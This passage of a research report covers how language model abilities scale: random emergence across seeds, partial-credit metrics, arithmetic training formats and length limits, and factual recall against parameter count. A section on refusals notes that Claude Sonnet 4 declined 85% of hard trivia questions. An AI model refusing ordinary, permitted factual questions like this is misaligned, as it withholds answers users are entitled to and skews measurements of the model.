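A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs succeed at four successive model sizes, and that a successful run scores 90% while a failed run scores zero. The average score rises steadily, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. If a researcher trains one model at each size, the most likely scores are 0, 0, 90% and 90%, which look like a sudden jump at the third size. By chance, the jump could instead come at another size, or the score could rise and then fall.

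The split into two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change, so exact match didn't cause it. They did find one real threshold, since highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers (successive stages of processing) or two attention heads per layer (components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on). That threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained a single series of models could easily have misplaced it.

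They saw a similar split in larger models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of each network with random values, and trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around that level or better. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%. Adding examples of a task thus had much the same effect as using a larger model, and developers can generate as many synthetic examples as they need.

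Across the 80 seeds, the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster with no such split, so models with nearly the same loss could still score differently on the exam.

Neither experiment reproduces the GPT-3 result. The addition models were small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours, and they were tested on numbers longer than any they had trained on. Even the one-layer models, which never succeeded at 40 digits, added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. The exam experiment mostly measured whether a damaged model could relearn an answer format. It is unclear how often large models split like this on ordinary sums, since no one is likely to pay for 200 training runs of a frontier model.

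In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside models when an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model saw a list of numbers up to 9, then the same list again up to 8, and had to continue with 9. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a different point for each seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did.

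The jump coincided with a change in the relevant attention heads, which had spread their attention roughly evenly over the earlier text and then began to concentrate it on the tokens needed for the task. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of the model saved before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns of the next saved copy. This recovered most of the improvement. The model itself had changed abruptly, and because the researchers measured probability directly, scoring answers as simply right or wrong could not have created the jump.

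The tasks mostly involved copying and completing patterns, so they are only indirect evidence about addition. In another experiment, closer to arithmetic, a small network received 16 bits and had to compute 16 new ones, each determined by whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps, one for each output bit the network learned. When the researchers steered its attention towards the correct input bits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

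### Why a smooth curve found afterwards may not give a forecast

Giving partial credit can turn a sudden jump in arithmetic scores into a smooth curve, but the jump may still have been unpredictable. Wei made this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, in reply to the "mirage" argument. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them. Partial-credit scores are valuable if they help predict exact accuracy, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they did.

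Per-digit accuracy, the smooth score, is hard to convert into exact match. Suppose a model gets 90% of the digits right in ten-digit answers. If every answer has one wrong digit, exact match is zero. If the errors are independent, it is about 35%. If one answer in ten is wrong in every digit and the rest are perfect, it is 90%. Per-digit accuracy is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect forecast of it would only narrow exact match to somewhere between 0 and 90%.

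Even if digit errors are independent, a small mistake in forecasting per-digit accuracy causes a larger relative error in predicted exact match as answers get longer. If the forecaster expects the next model to get 90% of digits right and it actually gets 95%, the predicted exact match is 35% instead of 60% on a ten-digit answer, and 4% instead of 21% on a thirty-digit answer. The forecaster also has to guess whether per-digit accuracy will keep rising or level off, and results from a few small models may fit both possibilities equally well.

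It is also hard to know which smooth score to use. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the analogy of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. Jump height increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach should obviously measure height, but with a complicated reasoning task, people may not know how to break it into simpler parts until they, or a model, have solved it. A researcher can try several scores after the fact and pick the one that gives a smooth curve, but a forecaster has to choose beforehand.

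More recent evidence is encouraging for tasks that people already know how to solve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, the models scored close to zero until about 10²² operations, so the smaller models' scores showed no trend to extrapolate. The researchers then made the problems gradually easier, for example by showing a worked solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and training compute.

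This meant that even very weak models could contribute to a forecast. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the weaker model's choice of each token. Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the unaided score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A forecast from a standard curve fitted to the same small models without hints was 13 points too low.

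The result supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that models can improve steadily while their scores stay at zero, and the method goes further by predicting the exact score. However, the large model already existed, so the prediction was tested against a known result. The method also requires showing the models worked solutions, which nobody has for an ability that no one has thought to test.

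## Training models on generated arithmetic

Arithmetic is unusually well suited to synthetic data because a short program can generate any number of correct sums. A developer mainly has to decide which problems to include and how to write them down. The written format can determine whether a model learns to add at all.

Much of the later work on training models on generated arithmetic builds on *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The paper's main model had 10.6 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the smallest GPT-3 model, and treated each digit as one token. The researchers trained it from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, then tested it on pairs of numbers that weren't in the training data.

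### One sum in four formats

Lee and colleagues wrote the same problems in four ways. For 128 + 367, the model learned to write the following:

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Plain | 495 |
| Reversed | 594 |
| Simplified scratchpad | digit 5, carry 1; digit 9, carry 0; digit 4, carry 0; answer 495 |
| Detailed scratchpad | the length of each number; then 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, so digit 5, carry 1; 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so digit 9, carry 0; 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so digit 4, carry 0; answer 495 |

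In the plain format, the model has to write the answer's highest digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit in the problem. For example, 148 + 351 is 499, but 148 + 352 is 500, so changing the last digit of the problem changes the first digit of the answer. So the model has to work out all the carries internally before it writes anything.

A reversed answer starts with the units, as people do on paper. Each new digit then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column before. That leaves 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn, however long the numbers are. The model can always infer the unwritten carry from the previous column. If that column's digits were 8 and 7, there was a carry. If they were 4 and 5, there was a carry only if the answer digit is 0. The scratchpad formats write out each carry, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

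### Where accuracy jumped

The last column of this table multiplies the number of examples by the average number of tokens in each.

| Format | Examples needed for about 100% accuracy | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 (about 87%) | 13 | more than 130,000 |
| Reversed | about 2,500 to over 4,000 | 15 | about 38,000 to over 60,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
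| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

The reversed format has a range because Lee and colleagues give two figures, one for where the sudden improvement came and a higher one for the comparison with scratchpads. Either way, a model of fixed size went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000. It could not have memorised the answers, since 4,000 examples cover only 0.4% of the million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000.

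Training on scratchpads requires fewer examples, but each one is much longer, so training on the reversed format takes the least compute. The reversed format also takes less compute to use, because a model trained on detailed scratchpads generates about 258 tokens to answer one three-digit sum.

To explain the jump, Lee and colleagues compared learning to add with filling in a large table. The sums of all pairs of numbers below 100 form a table with 10,000 entries, but each entry is its row's number plus its column's number. Each known sum therefore links a row to a column, and with enough of these links, the rest of the table can be worked out. A standard algorithm for completing such tables and a model learning two-digit addition both improved sharply at about 1,500 examples.

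The model must be doing more than this, however. The algorithm can't fill in a row that has no known entries, whereas the model trained on reversed answers still scored about 100% on sums involving numbers left out of training, even when half of all numbers were left out. It did worse when training excluded every number ending in 5, getting only 66% of sums with such numbers right.

The written steps don't have to describe what the model does internally. Lee and colleagues also trained models on simplified scratchpads with random digits and carries but correct final answers. These models needed more examples, but they too reached full accuracy.

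How a format divides up the work matters even more for harder operations. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, trained a model with 124 million parameters to multiply numbers of up to five digits without writing any steps. On pairs of five-digit numbers, it scored 1% with ordinary notation and 2% with reversed answers. Adding zeros to make all numbers the same length raised the score to 59%, and combining this with reversal raised it to 100%. Reversal would have seemed almost useless for multiplication if it had been tested only by itself.

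In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a small model for 20 times as many steps, which brought addition and subtraction to 100% accuracy but left multiplication and division at 8%. Division reached 86.7% with a new scratchpad that followed school long division and training problems ordered from easy to hard. Kasliwal made both changes at once, so the new scratchpad may not account for all of the improvement. Multiplication still failed because its scratchpad required the model to add as many as nine numbers in a single step.

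### Choosing which sums to include

Choosing numbers at random gives a lopsided set of problems. If a program picks two numbers below 1,000, only one pair in 10,000 will have two single-digit numbers. Sums with one or two carries are also much more common than sums with none or three.

Lee and colleagues corrected the imbalances in both digit length and number of carries. Their 10,000 examples included all 100 single-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with roughly equal numbers requiring zero, one, two and three carries. This improved accuracy in every category. A model trained on random pairs did relatively badly even on two-digit addition, probably because it had seen too few such sums.

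### Numbers longer than any in training

Models trained on generated arithmetic can add numbers they have never seen, as long as they have trained on numbers of the same length. They usually fail completely on other lengths. Lee and colleagues trained one model on sums of up to seven digits, and it couldn't add eight-digit numbers. Another model, trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers, couldn't add two-digit numbers.

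Training on detailed steps didn't help the model add numbers longer than those it had trained on. When a model trained on three-digit scratchpads had to add 8,465 and 3,541, it dropped a digit from each number, correctly added 846 and 351, and answered 1,197.

Part of the problem is how transformers keep track of order. The simplest scheme, absolute position encoding, gives the model a signal for each token's position in the text. In a sum of two three-digit numbers, the units digits are always the third and seventh tokens, so the model can learn to add whatever is in those positions. In a sum of two four-digit numbers, the units digits are the fourth and ninth tokens, so that rule no longer works.

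Shen and colleagues tried to make models less dependent on fixed places. They trained the 124-million-parameter model on 120,000 sums of up to ten digits in three formats, all of which wrote out the steps:

| Format | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces between characters | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Remaining digits and partial answer repeated at each step | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

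The last format worked only in models that had already trained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues got about the same improvement without the longer format by changing the position encoding. They replaced the absolute positions with random tags, which let the model tell identical digits apart without learning fixed places for them.

Later methods extended the range much further. *Position as Probability* lists results from two 2024 papers in its 2025 survey of such methods. With Abacus embeddings, which tell the model each digit's place within its number, a model trained on 20-digit sums got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right. With index hints, which are extra tokens labelling matching digits, and a position encoding called FIRE, a model trained on 40-digit sums reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. With the same hints but other position encodings, accuracy on 100-digit sums was 0%.

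In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) took language models of up to 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on generated addition problems. The models were nearly perfect within the trained lengths, but their accuracy collapsed on longer problems. The researchers then tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but accuracy still dropped sharply beyond it.

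### The order in which models learn digits

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can get half the digits in its answers right and still be far from having learned half of the method for addition. The paper followed networks of the same size as Lee's through training on four tasks: adding four numbers of up to three digits, multiplying numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, deciding which of two four-digit numbers is larger, and sorting four numbers of three or four digits.

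The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. People work in the opposite order because each carry comes from the column to the right. Reversing the answers didn't change the order in which the models learned the digits, and it slowed training overall, although Lee and colleagues had found that reversed answers worked far better. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Lee's models added two numbers and had few examples to learn from, while these models added four numbers and had a million examples.

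The models probably learn the highest digit first because it is the easiest to guess. If one of the four numbers starts with a 9, the total is probably large. But the last digit of one number alone doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers could end in anything. A model that learns from simple correlations therefore starts with a rough estimate and refines it. The models' early answers were often wrong by hundreds, and these errors shrank steadily during training.

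Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues tested whether the later digits depend on the earlier ones by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits, getting each wrong about 90% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When answers were reversed, the same thing happened if the thousands digit was correct but the model got no feedback on it.

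The order of learning differed in the other tasks. In multiplication, the models learned from both ends of the answer towards the middle. In comparison, they learned several skills at once, and these briefly interfered with each other. A model would first learn that 9,157 is larger than 1,157. It would then get worse at such pairs while learning to write an equals sign between identical numbers, because three of the four digits match. It later recovered, so extrapolating from its scores during the dip would have given the wrong trend.

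When sorting lists of numbers, a model sometimes mixed digits between two of them, for example turning 6,589 and 6,682 into 6,582 and 6,689. The fully trained model got only 1.7% of ordinary test problems wrong. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues then gave it lists in which two numbers were close, like the pair above. It mixed their digits on 6.6% of lists where comparing the hundreds digits and comparing the units digits would put the two numbers in opposite orders, and on 3.6% of lists where both comparisons gave the same order.

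The failure was much larger for a model trained to sort numbers drawn at random from 0 to 9,999, 90% of which have four digits. The model scored 100% on test problems of the same kind but under 10% when the four numbers to be sorted had one, two, three and four digits.

Addition held up much better on unusual problems. The researchers took models that scored above 97% on ordinary sums and tested them on three kinds of harder ones:

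| Test problems | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Numbers that differ only in their last digit | 99.98% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Totals within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 95.3% |

So learning in an unusual order doesn't necessarily lead to a fragile skill. The evidence that it causes failures comes mainly from sorting and comparison, where the skills compete. (The paper also reports that ten open language models became less accurate as word problems gained extra clauses, but that doesn't show that they learned arithmetic in the same way.)

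Larger models still learned the highest digits first rather than following a more human order. This was true of networks with 20 million and 100 million parameters, and of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. Scratchpads that split the numbers into hundreds, tens and units cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000 or even 1,000. With the fastest scratchpad, the model still learned the thousands digit first, then the other three almost together.

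Per-digit accuracy, which gives credit for partly correct answers, shows that a model is making progress but not which parts of the method it has mastered. Suppose a model always gets the thousands and hundreds digits of a four-digit answer right and guesses the other two. It gets 55% of digits right on average but only 1% of whole answers. It can estimate a total quite well, but it hasn't learned the units column, where a child would start.

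### From bare sums to word problems

Training a model on bare sums doesn't guarantee that it can use arithmetic in ordinary text. Shen and colleagues mixed generated sums with short conversations in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. Few of the conversations used four- or five-digit numbers, so the model had to learn to add those mainly from the bare sums. It got 98% of five-digit sums right when they were bare but only 12% in conversations, no better than without the generated sums. Putting random spaces in the sums raised accuracy in conversations to 82%. Removing the position encoding instead raised it to 99%, but accuracy on bare sums fell to 1%.

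Training on generated arithmetic gives better results when the model also trains on word problems. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) generated about 1.3 million problems in basic arithmetic, fractions and percentages, and trained models on these before training them on solutions to GSM8K's school word problems. For FlanT5-Large, the arithmetic stage raised accuracy from 22.4% to 27.7% on GSM8K and from 45.0% to 73.3% on MultiArith, a simpler set of problems. Accuracy probably rose less on GSM8K because many errors there come from choosing the wrong steps, which arithmetic practice doesn't fix.

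The benefit of the arithmetic stage also depended on the training that followed. After training on about 7,000 word-problem solutions, GPT2-Large scored 7.1% on GSM8K with the arithmetic stage and 8.5% without it. After training on about 175,000 solutions, it scored 24.3% with the stage and 19.9% without it.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the evidence for large general models is less precise. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, got disproportionate gains from adding a small share of mathematics and code late in training. *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) credits synthetic data with significant improvements in Alibaba's Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. Neither paper separates arithmetic from the rest of mathematics in these claims, so they give little indication of how much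 training on generated sums would improve a large model's addition.

### Format and the apparent effect of size

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest figures for larger models. They fine-tuned three GPT-3 models on 1,000 addition problems in each format. The test prompts contained no solved examples, which helps explain the low scores before fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
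|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Curie | 0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Davinci (largest) | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |

Model size makes no difference to accuracy on three-digit addition when the training examples include detailed scratchpads. When the examples are plain sums, the two smaller models solve almost none of the problems and the largest solves a third, so addition looks like an ability that emerges with size. A researcher who tried only the plain format could easily have concluded that small models can't learn to add three-digit numbers from 1,000 examples.

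A forecast based only on parameters, tokens and compute would miss the effect of how the sums are written. A developer knows the format and can experiment with small models to find where accuracy jumps. But the results may not carry over to a model already trained on a lot of ordinary text. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Davinci on subtraction, it scored 84.8% with the plain format, 66.0% with reversed answers and 15.4% with simplified scratchpads. They suggest that it first had to unlearn the usual way of writing answers.

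The limit on length is easier to forecast. Without special position encodings or formats, the models in these experiments often had near 100% accuracy up to the longest numbers they had trained on and near zero just beyond that length. For such a model, the longest sum in the training data is probably a better predictor than parameter count of whether it can add two twelve-digit numbers.

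## Factual recall and model size

A model that has learned to add can work out sums it has never seen, but it can only guess the year a university opened if it has never come across that year. Training has to store each such fact in the parameters, so factual recall depends more directly on model size than arithmetic does.

Researchers measure the size of such a record in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a founding year between 1500 and 2025. Picking one year from these roughly 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits. Knowing that some centuries are more likely than others would reduce this only slightly.

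### How much a parameter can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts fit into a model by inventing up to 20 million people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and a program turned these details into short biographies. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, the details came to about 47 bits per person, plus some for the name. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added almost no information because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters.

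The facts were random, so the researchers knew how much information the biographies contained. They used how well a trained model predicted the biographies to calculate the minimum number of bits it could have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes when each fact was presented 1,000 times in training. It was about 1 bit per parameter when each fact was presented 100 times.

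In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They increased the amount of data until the models stopped memorising more, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to store each parameter raised this average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted any information in the model that would help compress its training data, whether or not the model could use it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts about people, which their earlier work had shown a model can recall when asked.

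For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ceilings are:

| Estimate | Total capacity | In gigabytes | Founding years at 9 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 16 billion bits | 2.0 | 1.8 billion |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 28.8 billion bits | 3.6 | 3.2 billion |

The last column leaves out the space needed to store the names attached to the years. Even so, the ceilings are high. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. But Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text was about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times the higher ceiling, so the model could not have stored most of the detail in that text.

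Real models probably store far fewer facts than this. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with worthless text, so that only one token in eight was useful. For facts that appeared 100 times, this cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Facts also share a model's capacity with grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that this leaves a capacity for random facts orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. Because capacity is shared, a small change in the training mixture can abruptly change how much of it goes to facts, according to work summarised in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026).

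The number of bits a model stores per parameter isn't fixed either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, but with different small transformers, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier estimates were too low because the models had too little training and tuning. They trained tiny one-layer models on 45 to 49,920 random facts, presenting each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for each person, place or thing. That table grew along with the number of facts, so the result doesn't mean that a model can store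 more facts with almost no extra parameters.

### Model size and topic frequency

Whether a model learns a particular fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training text, so a ceiling on capacity isn't enough to predict which facts it will learn. Most facts appear rarely. These are called long-tail facts, after the long, low end of a graph that ranks facts by frequency.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The most common topic was energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and the rarest was preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Their main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token.

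A program called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Matching details raised the reference's score, and contradictory ones lowered it. The researchers then multiplied this score by another model's rating of how relevant the reference was. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked its accuracy and left out the lead author's ratings. In a sample of 288 references, the program never passed an invented one, though it failed to confirm some real ones that contained errors.

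The fitted formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \qquad z = 1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | 1,000 works | 10,000 works | 100,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
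|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| 40 billion | 19% | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| 400 billion | 51% | 62% | 72% | 81% |

Making the model ten times larger raises the score much more than choosing a topic with ten times as many works. On a topic with 10,000 works, going from 40 to 400 billion parameters raises the score from 27% to 62%. With the 40-billion-parameter model, switching to a topic with 100,000 works raises it only to 37%. By this formula, a model one-tenth the size would need a topic with about 1,600 times as many works to reach the same score.

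This probably understates how much repetition helps a single fact. A topic with ten times as many papers mostly has more papers to remember, not the same papers mentioned ten times as often. Citation counts come closer to measuring repetition, and larger models did recall less-cited papers. The median paper had 2,419 citations among the references that Llama 3.1 8B got right, and 806 among those that the 405-billion-parameter version got right.

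Smith and colleagues explain the formula by interference between facts. A model has to store more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. More parameters reduce the interference, and more mentions of a fact make it easier to distinguish from the others. They present this as a motivation for the curve, not a derivation, and other mechanisms could produce a similar shape.

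Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in the scores, and adding topic frequency raises the share to 60%. Smith and colleagues also report that the share rises to between 74% and 94% within single model families, but these figures somewhat overstate the improvement. Those fits appear to use each model's average over all topics, which removes much of the noise, and they include only three to six models each. When the researchers fitted the averages of all 16 models together, size alone explained 79%.

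Some of the unexplained 40% must be chance, since each combination of model and topic has only about ten references. But models of the same size also differ a lot. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, higher than the 0.22 of Gemma 3 27B, a model more than three times as large. Training matters too, and a small model trained on the right synthetic text can also outperform a larger one.

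The formula is least reliable for the smallest and largest models. The smallest models' output looked more like a repeated template than faulty recall. For example, eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and the topic has only 32 known works, so it is poorly suited to a test that asks for ten good references.

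### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Many companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so Li used the relationship in reverse and tried to estimate size from how many obscure facts a model could recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and one from the fourth tier is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest questions require naming a little-known computer scientist's research field and something associated with that person's work.

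Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models with publicly known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score over the seven tiers rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance in scores. On the fitted line, a model with 100 billion parameters scores about 56%, and one with a trillion scores about 72%.

Estimates of size are much rougher than that R-squared suggests. The 90% prediction interval is about 3.2-fold either way, so a model estimated at 1 trillion parameters could plausibly have between about 310 billion and 3.2 trillion. When predicting a model's score from its known size, the same scatter amounts to roughly 8 points either way. That is quite useful for forecasting the average, and much better than anyone could have done for GPT-3's addition.

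The line is straight partly because it averages seven tiers, each with its own curve. Li describes each curve as a sigmoid, which is flat while models are too small, rises over some range of sizes, and then levels off. Across the 93 models, a tenfold increase in size adds 7 points on the first tier, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the seventh. A test using only one hard tier would show a flat stretch for small models, much like the one in GPT-3's addition scores. The full set of questions covers the whole range of obscurity, so scores on at least one tier are rising at any model size.

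Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' factual recall better than the number used per token, with R-squared values of 0.67 and 0.41 respectively. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. Smith and colleagues also found that such models roughly follow the trend for dense models when plotted by total size.

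### Facts have not become cheaper to store

For many abilities, newer models do as well as much larger old ones. Other researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", under which ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores on Li's test would rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size.

Li checked this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the trend could easily be zero. The same kind of calculation for other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published, gave a very different picture for tests that involve more reasoning:

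| Test | Gain per month at the same model size | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 points | 10 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0.58 points | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 0.82 points | 25 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1.99 points | 30 |

Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but facts can't. A model may find a shorter or more general method for solving equations, which then helps with thousands of problems, but it has no shorter way to store thousands of unrelated founding years. So a forecaster who assumes that next year's small model will match this year's large one may be right about science problems but wrong about obscure facts.

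The flat trend is good evidence about released models but weaker evidence that future models must follow it. The limit on compression would restrict factual recall only if models had already used all their capacity, and the capacity estimates suggest that they may not have. The trend may instead be flat because developers have put little effort into teaching models obscure facts. The SimpleQA data also cover only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish.

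### How the questions shape the result

In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Benjamin Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis from the first version of Li's paper. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot, so the fitted line was too shallow and the size estimates for top models were too large. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though they didn't trust the new estimate either.

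Li replied that, given this spread, "no single point estimate is honest", and revised the paper. The results above come from the revised version, which does not penalize wrong answers and drops 89 faulty questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The broader results were much more stable. In every reasonable subset that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, scores rose by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size, and the trend over time stayed close to flat.

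The way Li chose the questions probably makes scores track model size more closely than they would on a random set of facts. Six "landmark" models of increasing size defined the tiers. A question went into the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answered it correctly and the third didn't. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, on the grounds that it was probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Some probably were ambiguous, but others may have been facts that the smaller model happened to know and the larger one didn't, so the test can't measure how often that happens. SimpleQA wasn't built this way, and scores on it also tracked size closely (an R-squared of 0.90 for the ten models), so selection can't fully explain the link.

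Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may well have stored as many facts. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

### Predicting a single fact

Both studies predict averages, but a user usually wants to know whether a model knows one particular fact. How well known the subject is predicts this only moderately well. Among the 345 computer scientists in Li's test, citation measures explained about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised them. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data, probably because Dao's name appears in tutorials and documentation for FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software. Dan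 Suciu, with 24,000 citations, scored only 18%. But Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the answer key gives Suciu's field as programming languages, while most of Suciu's best-known work is on databases. Some apparent gaps in the models' knowledge may therefore be errors in the test.

A subject can be famous even if a particular fact about it is rarely mentioned. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, for example, but few of them include its opening date. Li grouped places and institutions by how many language editions of Wikipedia covered them. For the most obscure group, models answered 30% of name questions and 26% of year questions correctly. For the most prominent group, they answered 73% of name questions correctly but only 47% of year questions.

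The result also depends on what counts as knowing a fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) covers obscure questions on which reliable sources give different accounts. As Qwen3.5 models grew from 2 to 397 billion parameters, the share of questions for which they gave at least one verified answer rose from about 19% to 92%. In the same responses, the share answered completely rose from under 2% to 32%.

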